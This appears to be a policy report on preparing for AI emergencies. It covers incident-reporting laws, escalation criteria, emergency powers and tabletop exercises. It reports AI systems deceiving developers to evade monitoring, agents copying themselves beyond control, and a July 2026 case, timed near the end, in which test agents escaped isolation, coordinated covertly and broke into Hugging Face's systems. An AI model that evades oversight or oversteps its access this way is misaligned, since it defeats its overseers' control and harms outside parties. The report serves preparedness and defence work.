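| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
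| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have already appeared across experiments and real use, so by their evidence the world has passed Level 1. The scale is therefore most useful for noticing a change, such as a move from isolated incidents to a consistent pattern. Like a national terrorism threat level, it can help officials judge how worried to be in general, but not whether to act on a particular report. It also suits a danger that builds up gradually, as the researchers expect loss of control to do, but a sudden escape could take the world from Level 2 to Level 5 before anyone had announced Level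 3.

### What developers must report

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report some AI incidents. The EU has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and for the most capable general-purpose models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
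| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of the systems | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| What | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents | Serious incidents |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Usually the national market surveillance authority | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
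| Time limit | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after deciding that an incident occurred | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | Formally August 2026, in practice probably December 2027 or later | August 2025 |

California's law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

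- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

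Deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that developers must report before anyone has been harmed. If thieves steal the weights of a model that could help them make a pathogen, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until somebody is hurt. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it applies only to events that already meet the definition. And as Gomez and colleagues point out, the developer would have difficulty learning about injuries that happen far away and months later. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is stricter and calls for developers to report stolen weights within five days.

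New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Davis Polk writes that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law. New York's 72-hour reporting limit is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it may start later. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a description in which the 72 hours begin only when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. If engineers noticed on 1 March that a model had deceived its monitors, and the company concluded on 25 March that this was a critical safety incident, New York's deadline would be 28 March. California's would be 16 March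 if noticing the deception counts as discovery, or 9 April if discovery also requires the company's conclusion.

### What the EU postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act, delaying many of the rules for high-risk systems but not the duty to report serious incidents, which still applies from 2 August 2026 under Article 73. The dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* show that the amendment postponed the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set out their providers' main obligations. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, it is doubtful whether many companies have a system that legally counts as high-risk and so falls under the reporting duty.

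The reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone it. This duty matters more for catastrophes because it covers the models most likely to escape control or help with a weapon. It is also much vaguer, and developers rely on the Code of Practice for specific time limits.

### What the receiving office can do

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public. It can pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The law's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, sets no deadline for the review and gives the office no power to order a developer to act. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* offers an online portal for the reports. If there is an imminent danger to life,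 however, the developer must contact whichever authority is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". The company would have to work out during the crisis whether that meant the police, the FBI or a public health department.

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of hearing about an incident and notify the Commission immediately. A company can send an incomplete report and complete it later, which is sensible when it doesn't yet know what went wrong. If it investigates, it must tell the authority before altering the system in any way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes.

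A seven-day reporting deadline is reasonable for a faulty recruitment tool but far too long for a model that is copying itself. The Future Society summarises the problem as "reporting is not response".

### Eight questions for deciding when to escalate

Participants in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* wanted governments to agree on escalation thresholds before a crisis. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes three severity classes for loss of control, each linked to a set of scenarios. Gomez and colleagues offer a more general flowchart of eight questions with three possible results: "escalate" (bring in other governments), "alert" (share information or offer help), or no international action needed.

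Suppose an American company sells an AI agent that manages hospital computer networks in several European countries. After an update, the agent at a hospital in Lisbon deletes patient records and their backups, and the hospital cancels operations for two days. Portuguese officials would work through the questions as follows:

1. Was AI a cause? The hospital's logs show the agent deleting the files, so the answer is yes. If the cause were unclear, officials would keep the case open while they looked for evidence.
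2. Is the system in scope? Many laws exclude military systems, but this procedure has no exclusions.
3. Does an immediate trigger apply? There are three: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment; and a developer that cannot confirm its ability to correct or shut down a system. The company can still shut the agent down, so none applies.
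4. Is the incident part of a pattern? Officials look for earlier incidents with the same root cause. They go back about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar use or group of victims, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models. They find none.
5. How severe is the harm? They identify the type of harm and rate it from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Levels 4 and 5 lead to escalation. They rate the Lisbon case at 3, "substantial".
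6. Does stopping the spread require other countries? Hospitals in Spain and France are installing the same update, and only the American company can withdraw it. Officials escalate the case.
7. Does permanent damage have consequences abroad? They would ask this only if the harm had stopped spreading.
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems may share? If so, they would issue an alert.

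Small changes to the case would change the result. If the company had withdrawn the update before any other hospital installed it, the case would have passed the sixth question, because the loss of records would be permanent but would not affect other countries. If staff had also stopped the agent just before it shut down intensive care, and rival products could fail in the same way, the result would be an alert. If ten more Portuguese hospitals had lost records that month, their combined harm might reach Level 4, although no single hospital exceeded Level 3. And if the agent had copied itself to a server that the company couldn't reach, officials would have escalated immediately, even with no harm to patients.

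Gomez and colleagues measure permanent damage by *D*, the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. If the Lisbon hospital lost 10,000 records and could rebuild 9,000 from paper copies, *D* would be 0.1. On the first day, nobody may know whether the paper copies exist, so officials should use the highest value that fits the evidence, in this case 1, and lower it if the copies are found. This reasoning comes from environmental economics. When damage may be permanent and its extent is unknown, keeping options open is worth some sacrifice, because officials can downgrade a case later but cannot recover a missed chance to contain it.

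They also assess *D* separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and restoring society. A government might block a poisoned source of training data within hours, but removing its influence from the models could require retraining them, and public trust might take years to return. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for that stage and every later one.

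Gomez and colleagues tested the procedure on ten real incidents and on invented variations of them. They found that reporting systems are likely to miss incidents if they wait for confirmed harm, judge each incident alone, or rely on legal terms that nobody can measure quickly. For example, a court might take a year to decide whether a system has infringed fundamental rights, whereas an official can count cancelled operations in an afternoon.

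The procedure has several weaknesses. Its harm categories come from a system for classifying past incidents, so some are hard to apply quickly, and the severity scale has no adequate category for manipulation or psychological harm. Looking for patterns requires records from many companies, and no central body has them. The paper also leaves open which institution would run the procedure, so governments would still need to choose someone who can answer the eight questions at any hour.

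### How the world declares a health emergency

The International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, solve part of this problem by separating notification from declaration. When a country detects an outbreak, its designated office asks whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours, even if it has not confirmed the cause. Smallpox, wild poliovirus, SARS and new human strains of influenza always require notification.

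The organisation's director-general then decides, with advice from a committee of experts, whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". Notification has a low threshold because it mainly causes a government some paperwork and embarrassment, but declaration has a higher one because it can disrupt trade and travel worldwide. Early notification does not guarantee a quick decision. The committee was divided over Covid-19 when it first met in January 2020, and the director-general declared an emergency a week later.

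Gomez and colleagues modelled their immediate triggers on the list of diseases that countries must always report to the World Health Organization. But AI has no equivalent body, and they found no international mechanism that is both mandatory and specific to AI. A developer in California might report an incident to the state within 15 days, but Portugal might learn about the danger only if somebody chose to share the information.

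In 2018, humanitarian agencies replaced their three emergency levels with a single decision on whether to scale up their response. A government that has to answer yes or no cannot put off action by choosing a middle level, though it may hesitate longer before saying yes.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A monitor sensitive enough to catch rare emergencies will raise many false alarms. Suppose a developer's monitor checks a million AI sessions a day, and one session every ten days is truly dangerous. The monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000. It will produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, or roughly 10,000 for every dangerous session. If flagged sessions then go through an independent second check that catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, false alarms fall to about ten a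 day, and the two checks together still catch 98 per cent of dangerous sessions.

The break-even calculation also applies to escalation. If a needless escalation costs $2 million, and acting early in a real emergency saves $200 million, escalation is worthwhile when the probability of a real emergency exceeds about 1 per cent. About 99 in 100 cases just above that threshold will be false alarms. Unless politicians accept this in advance, they will probably punish the first official who follows the rule.

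False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate, because people stop responding. Gomez and colleagues warn that escalating when AI's role is still unclear could cause needless disruption and weaken confidence in the process, while waiting could let avoidable harm spread. Their "alert" result reduces the problem by letting officials take a smaller step than mobilising several governments.

Preparedness still requires estimating probabilities at this stage, since somebody has to judge how likely it is that the alarm is real. This is easier than estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, because the event has already begun, officials can examine logs and question witnesses, and they will often learn within days whether they were right.

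### Why companies may stay silent

A developer that reports an incident may face lawsuits, lost customers and scrutiny from regulators. If it stays silent about a near miss, nobody else may well ever find out. Gomez and colleagues criticise the EU's system because it largely lets the developer judge how important a near miss is, although the developer has the strongest commercial reason to play it down. Even when a near miss is connected to a serious incident, the Code of Practice may let the developer wait to disclose it until the final report, up to 60 days after resolving the incident.

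One remedy is to reduce the risks companies take when they report. California exempts the reports from its public records law. According to Berman and Oberfield, New York's governor made clear that companies could limit their liability by explaining which parts of an incident were outside their control. International aviation goes further and separates safety investigations from questions of blame, so pilots and airlines have less reason to hide mistakes. The same approach could work for AI near misses, but it would be hard to defend after a disaster in which a company had ignored repeated warnings.

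Other remedies make it riskier for companies to stay silent about an incident. SB 53 provides for civil penalties and bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees reporting a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. Somani and colleagues recommend whistleblower protection and want governments to consider mandatory reporting. According to the law firm Freshfields, the EU's draft guidance requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system, such as a hospital, to take over the provider's reporting duties if it cannot reach the provider, for example after 24 hours without an answer.

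California's law places no such duty on customers or cloud companies, unless they are frontier developers themselves. They can use the public channel, but the office does not have to read what they send.

Confidentiality also means that hospitals cannot protect themselves against a fault they have never heard about, and other developers cannot check their own models for it. California's emergency office must publish yearly summaries from 1 January 2027, containing only anonymous, combined information. These might show that deception by AI models was becoming more common, but hospitals could not tell from them which product to switch off.

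## Legal powers, response staff and exercises for an AI emergency

In the Lisbon hospital case, Portuguese officials escalate because Spanish and French hospitals are installing a faulty update that only the American developer can withdraw. Public authorities need the legal power to make the company act if it hesitates, engineers who can check that it has withdrawn the update, and telephone numbers for the right officials in Madrid and Paris. Many governments have such arrangements for floods and cyberattacks, but few have extended them to AI.

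### National plans and who leads them

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the dangers to monitor and prevent. The detail is in separate guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services, which a national standards committee issued that September. Zhang and colleagues report that these guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also recommend measures for four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and rebuilding. According to The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), China was the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis in February 2026, though this slightly overstates how much the national plan itself covers AI.

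China's Emergency Response Law uses the same four phases for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics, so an AI company's plan should at least fit with the plans of the officials it would have to work with. But Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese AI rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. A company could have a good plan for a model that somebody has tampered with but none for a model that is copying itself.

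Australia decided in December 2025 to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. The Strategist warns that officials may then fall back on the plan for cyber incidents, which Australia defines as events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot could teach somebody to make a biological weapon without affecting any of these. The cyber plan would put the cybersecurity minister in charge and might leave out the AI developer and disease experts. The plan would probably work well enough for an attack on a hospital network, so Australia may need a supplement to it more than a separate system.

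UK government policy is for each risk in the National Security Risk Assessment to have a lead department, which plans for the risk and takes charge if it happens. Since the government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, it is less clear who would lead if a model escaped its developer's control. An AI-assisted attack on hospitals could plausibly fall to the department for health, the one that deals with AI companies or the one responsible for the type of attacker. The Cabinet Office would have to decide quickly which department leads. It set up a single directorate for long-term resilience and crisis response in 2025, and has strengthened its own role in emergencies that affect the whole country.

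The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on a plan published the year before, also describes an assessment of 23 national response capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios. Officials carried it out in 2026, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged their conclusions. The assessment is internal, so the public cannot see which capabilities fell short or whether any would work in an AI emergency. Outside checks would be worth having, given that the national SARS plan may never have existed. The Cabinet Office has promised panels of independent experts to examine plans for the most serious crises, and ran a pilot in December 2025.

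The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for updating federal cyber-incident playbooks to cover AI, and for a centre where organisations could share information about AI security threats. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, welcomes the plan but calls it a "high-level blueprint" that leaves open who has authority to do what. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI models, lead work on AI risks across agencies, while a working group from the White House science office and the National Security Council coordinates policy. *AI Emergency Preparedness* had earlier proposed a new unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert the president's security advisers. The existing centre could start sooner than a new unit, but it may not know how to manage an emergency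 because its main work is testing models.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what CNAS describes as the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment. The models reached the internet and broke into another company's systems. According to The Future Society, the federal government still has no plan for when a system crosses a dangerous-capability threshold. The National Resilience Strategy of June 2026 may make such a plan less likely, because it directed officials to avoid speculative scenarios.

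### The power to give orders

Officials with no legal powers can only ask an AI company for help. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, warned in a report that the UK was in this position, and made 34 proposals for a long-delayed AI bill. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that ministers in a crisis might pull levers and find "they're not really attached to anything". He proposed powers to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict public access to their models. He also proposed that companies be required to report serious incidents and that officials hold regular exercises. According to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, the think tank also wants a national AI security strategy like the UK's strategy for biological threats.

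The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious harm, such as the loss of electricity, communications or health services. But its drafters did not have AI companies in mind, and Shaffer Shane doubts that laws 20 or 50 years old are the best way to deal with them. The government is reviewing the act. Even a new law would have limited force over a company whose staff and computers are all in California, although many companies would probably obey to keep their British customers.

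Shaffer Shane says preparedness means accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". People who put prevention first object to this way of thinking. The think tank's report includes prevention among its four objectives, but it is written for a country that hosts few of the leading developers and can't decide alone which models they build.

The order also has to suit the emergency. The Strategist lists several options, such as restricting who can use a model, changing its settings, returning to an earlier version, isolating the affected systems or asking data centres to act. Suppose criminals are using a model to attack banks, and an ambulance service uses the same model to send out its crews. An order to switch the model off would stop both, but suspending all accounts except those of vetted customers might stop most of the criminals and keep the ambulances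 running. Officials could choose the narrower order only if they already knew who depended on the model and the company had built a way to separate its customers.

Two kinds of technical control could support such orders. Chatham House (2026), a foreign-policy institute in London, recommends that governments and companies develop model shutdown procedures and "circuit breakers" before a crisis. A circuit breaker interrupts a model when it starts to produce something dangerous, such as the solution to a problem that has stalled someone building a weapon. A kill switch pauses or shuts down the whole system. In the United States, a proposal to require kill switches on advanced AI has bipartisan support, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system.

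CNAS makes the more modest proposal that officials work out how they would make information-sharing and safety tests compulsory if voluntary arrangements with developers prove inadequate. This would not give anyone power to stop a system, but an official who lacks basic information about a model would have trouble using a stronger power well.

### Who would do the work?

O'Brien, Williams and colleagues argue in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that the US government has too few AI security specialists to respond to a national crisis and would need months to hire more. They describe seven crises that could happen within two to five years, including an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure and a faulty defence system that causes military escalation. Federal agencies have some capable teams, but these are often small and overstretched. Most people with the right skills work for companies, universities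 and non-profits.

A small team would quickly run out of people. Keeping ten specialists on duty day and night takes 1,680 hours of work a week, or 42 people working 40 hours each. If a government employs only 15, each would have to work 112 hours a week. To keep to 40 hours, it needs 27 more people, and if only 60 per cent of reservists can come when called, the reserve list must have 45 names.

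O'Brien and colleagues recommend a National AI Reserve Corps of experts who already have security clearance, standby contracts that the government can activate at once, and faster clearance for everyone else. They also want each agency to list the experts it already employs. These measures would save weeks, but reservists from AI companies might be unavailable in an emergency because their employers would be dealing with it too. An engineer might also have to advise on whether to shut down their own employer's product. Conflict-of-interest rules guard against this but slow down hiring, and a government that relaxed them would need to keep such people away from decisions about their own employers.

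*AI Emergency Preparedness* also proposes some permanent staff. Trained people would answer a hotline for AI emergencies, and auditors would work inside the leading AI companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. Under the proposal, the auditors' main job would be to notice danger early. Later, an auditor with access to a company's systems could also check whether it had really shut down a model as ordered.

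Surge capacity includes more than staff. Much of what responders need in an AI emergency cannot be stored for years, as hospitals store masks, because it goes out of date quickly or does not exist until the emergency begins.

| Need | What a government can prepare | What it cannot store |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Clearances, contracts and a reserve list | Experience with a model released last week |
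| Legal orders | Drafts with the company's name left blank | The judgement about which service to cut off |
| Working computers | Spare machines and offline copies of important data | A guarantee that the copies are clean |
| Repairs | Money, test equipment and contacts with software maintainers | A fix for a flaw that nobody has found |
| Public warnings | An alert system and draft messages | Trust in the people who send them |

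### The repair backlog

Responders may stop an attack long before anyone repairs the weakness that allowed it. Software already has a long queue of repairs. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws found by AI. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the people who maintain the software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4 per cent of the total were marked as fixed, which shows that AI can find flaws much faster than people record fixes for them. Some of the others may be minor or already repaired, so the figure does not show that thousands of systems are open to attack.

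If maintainers could repair 50 flaws a week, they would need about 97 weeks to clear a backlog of 4,866, assuming nobody found any more. If AI found 60 new flaws a week, the backlog would grow by ten a week. Doubling the repair rate to 100 would shrink it by 40 a week, but clearing it would still take more than two years.

Starting with the most dangerous flaws would be faster. If 5 per cent of the 4,866 flaws could let an attacker into an essential service, maintainers working at the original rate could repair those 243 in about five weeks. Identifying them is the hard part, because a flaw that looks minor may become dangerous in combination with another. The teams would also have to sort new flaws as they kept arriving.

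Sending in extra programmers would not be enough, because the software flaws are spread across many projects, each with maintainers who know its code and worry about breaking something else. AI could write many of the repairs, but somebody trustworthy still has to test them. A government could provide computers for the tests and pay maintainers of widely used software to stay on call. Hospitals and power companies would then need staff to install the repairs, which could take longer than writing them.

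Some essential services would have to run without their usual computers in the meantime. Participants in RAND's exercises on AI emergencies asked for secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure. A hospital's backup could be as basic as printed medication lists and nurses who have practised using them.

### Contacts between governments

An AI emergency could easily involve a developer in one country, data centres in a second and victims in a third. Chatham House argues that governments should draft agreements for such cases in advance, because they will have no time to negotiate them from scratch in an emergency. Its model is the amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, that governments adopted in Kigali in 2016. American officials had drafted a text on cutting the use of a group of refrigerant gases years before other countries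 were willing to accept it.

A dormant agreement of this kind needs a fixed core that sets out each government's duties and how others will check that it meets them. The rest should be separate modules, so governments can use the ones that fit the crisis. Existing institutions should enforce as much of the agreement as possible. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to a market collapse caused by AI.

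The comparison with Kigali is limited because negotiators there knew which gases they wanted to cut back, and the damage would build up over decades. In an AI emergency, governments might not know for days which system was responsible, or might disagree about it. Chatham House acknowledges that whether governments use a draft will depend on political will at the time. The most useful drafts may therefore be narrow, such as a promise to preserve computer logs and answer another government's questions within an hour.

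Chatham House also recommends back-channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and teams of technical experts from allied countries who can travel or work together at short notice. It thinks the network of national AI safety institutes would be the best host for these teams, because the institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers. The network mostly connects countries that are on good terms, but CNAS recommends discussing emergency response with adversaries too, and *AI Emergency Preparedness* suggests starting with informal talks between experts.

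### What to tell the public

Many governments can already reach people quickly. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office sent two emergency alerts about a storm to roughly 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. People know how to take shelter from a storm, but if an AI system is attacking banks, they may not know whether to withdraw cash, unplug their devices or do nothing. The wrong advice could start a run on the banks. An attacker might disable the mobile networks that carry the alerts, so officials would also need arrangements with radio stations.

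Chatham House wants officials and technical experts to practise explaining a crisis together, to win public support without causing panic or blaming the wrong party. It proposes that allied governments investigate and announce the cause jointly, as the UK and EU did when they blamed Russia for a cyber threat in December 2024. A joint announcement is more credible if each government has examined the evidence itself, but reaching agreement takes time, so governments may first have to tell the public what to do, before anyone can say who is responsible.

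### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND has held more AI exercises than any other organisation discussed here. Girven, one of its researchers, writes that the team ran 52 in a year, each using one of nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a single scenario in 2025. Players took the roles of senior US security officials and had two hours to advise the president.

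The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents were acting on their own, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

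Before they learned this, the players found that their best responses to different culprits conflicted. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for war and protect Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted China in a broad coalition against them. If it was a rogue AI, they would need even closer cooperation with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further. Acting on the wrong theory could make the right response impossible. The players asked for a way to identify attackers quickly, but they also found measures that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attackers might have taken over.

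The players then tried to shut down dangerous machines but did not know which ones to choose or who could switch them off. Nobody had a detailed list of vulnerable infrastructure. Foreign companies had made many of the robots, so American officials would need those companies' help. The players doubted that the government could study an unfamiliar AI model fast enough without help from AI companies. They also wanted to know how a shutdown would affect the economy and how the public might react, including people who tried to fight the AI themselves.

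Smith and colleagues report that many players thought current response capabilities would be insufficient. This is weak evidence about what would happen in a real emergency, because the scenario assumed that the agents had already spread everywhere. The list of missing information is more useful, since officials can check whether anybody has that information. Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The players discussed what they would do, but did not have to find a real company's duty manager or get a real lawyer to approve an order.

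### Other exercises

Some of RAND's other scenarios start from different dangers. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that players' advice on human-level AI depended on how much time they thought they had. Players who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) suggest more monitoring of how AI spreads, better early warning of disease outbreaks and stronger intelligence work. Better outbreak warning would be useful whether or not AI was involved.

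In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day AI exercise with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. People from government, universities and business worked through several possible futures. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* presents the findings as preliminary. Such discussions can help officials recognise a new problem, but they do not test whether a particular order would reach a data centre in time.

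AI companies are also preparing. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been privately planning for the political backlash after an AI disaster. They expect the disaster to be a cyberattack, most likely one that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi in October that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. The planners assume that Democrats in Congress would move quickly to shut down AI. Much of their work is educating members of Congress, in the hope of influencing the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

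OpenAI said that its teams work through "a range of potential scenarios" and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Companies have good reason to consider how Congress might react, since a law written in a panic could be bad. But a company could rehearse for that thoroughly and still not know how to warn a hospital that its AI agent is about to delete patient records. The exercises may well cover such situations, and if so, the companies could show this by publishing some of the results.

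### What an exercise should measure

An exercise meant to protect the public should test whether people can stop the harm and keep essential services running. FedScoop's opinion article *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) gives a useful standard, in which the organisations agree before the exercise on what counts as success. They then record how long each decision takes, whether the action stops the attacker and how it affects the service. They also check that the evidence they send to partners is detailed enough to use.

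In a hypothetical exercise, a hospital's security team detects a malfunctioning AI agent in 10 minutes. The team takes three hours to find a manager with authority to disconnect it, and the developer needs another 40 minutes to block it everywhere else. The whole response takes 230 minutes. Software that halved the detection time would save five minutes. A deputy who could approve the disconnection within 15 minutes of the alarm would reduce the total to 65 minutes.

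Each delay should lead to a specific repair with a named person responsible, and the organisations should then repeat the test. FedScoop points out that completing the repair work does not prove that the defence improved. In the example, the hospital could appoint the deputy and still fail the second test because the deputy was asleep and had no authority to wake the developer's staff.

A national exercise should include the companies and services that would have to act, without telling them the date in advance. It should test at least one order that would hurt somebody, such as cutting off a model that hospitals use, because officials find harmless orders much easier to give. CNAS wants regular tabletop exercises with companies and non-profits, and a formal review after every real incident. These are a sensible start, but a tabletop exercise alone would not have revealed that the deputy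 was asleep.

### Preventing the abuse of emergency powers

A government with the power to restrict access to AI models in a crisis could block a service that its critics use, or cripple a competitor of a company it favors. It could also exaggerate a small incident to obtain that power. Chatham House proposes that emergency powers apply only under conditions defined in advance, that judges set limits on them and that governments be open about how they use them. Any restrictions should be temporary.

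Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* describes Britain's preparations for the Second World War, which are a partial precedent. Departments had a "War Book" with checklists and staff lists, which the Cabinet Office is now reviving. The government wrote its emergency laws to be reversible and kept them under Parliament's control. These safeguards did not prevent every injustice. Under wartime regulations the home secretary could detain people without trial, and in 1941 the country's highest court declined to examine whether he had reasonable grounds for one such detention. Legal limits are of little use if judges will not enforce them during the emergency.

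The Civil Contingencies Act contains stricter limits. Emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. An AI law could be stricter still. For instance, an order to cut off a model might expire after 72 hours unless a judge renewed it, and the government might have to publish its reasons within a month. The short limit would do little to hinder the response to a real emergency, because officials could show the judge the evidence they had gathered in the first three days.

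Chatham House wants emergency powers to become available automatically when conditions defined in advance are met, which would prevent ministers from inventing an emergency or delaying for political reasons. But an attacker who knew the conditions might imitate them to provoke a shutdown. It would be safer if meeting the conditions only permitted officials to act, and a named person decided what to do and had to justify the decision later.

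The technical controls need protection as well. Some players in the Robot Insurgency exercises worried that manufacturers could threaten security and civil rights by building remote shutdown switches into many connected products. A hacker could use these switches, and so could a later government with worse intentions. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, which would be much harder to abuse from a distance, but in an emergency somebody would have to reach every machine.

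## Would an AI emergency leave time to respond?

Preparedness assumes that once an emergency begins, there will be time to respond before the harm becomes irreversible. Responders might need that time, for example, to reach every machine and switch it off by hand. Floods and epidemics usually leave enough time for a response. People who put prevention first doubt that the worst AI catastrophes would, because a capable enough system might do irreversible damage before anyone understood what was happening.

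### How much the harm grows during a response

Suppose the harm doubles every *d* hours, and detection, decision and action together take *T* hours. By the time the response takes effect, the harm has grown by a factor of

2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup>

If a response takes 24 hours, harm that doubles once a day grows twofold in that time, and harm that doubles every six hours grows sixteenfold. Responding in 12 hours would limit the faster-growing harm to fourfold growth. The table is also based on the assumption that damage becomes irreparable at 1,000 times its initial size, which takes about ten doublings.

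| Harm doubles every | Growth in 24 hours | Growth in 12 hours | Time until irreparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 times | 1.4 times | 10 days |
| 6 hours | 16 times | 4 times | 60 hours |
| 1 hour | 17 million times | 4,096 times | 10 hours |

No real attack grows 17-million-fold in a day, because it runs out of targets first. The bottom row means only that a team that needs a day will arrive too late. Cutting its response time to 12 hours would not help, since the deadline is 10 hours, but cutting it to eight would. A government therefore needs some idea of the deadline before it pays for a faster response, or it may pay for an improvement that makes no difference.

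### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented test of these delays is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. It ran each model as thousands of agents, separate copies that act on their own. The agents found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. METR attributes roughly 95 per cent of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

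The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
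| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
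| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and related models |

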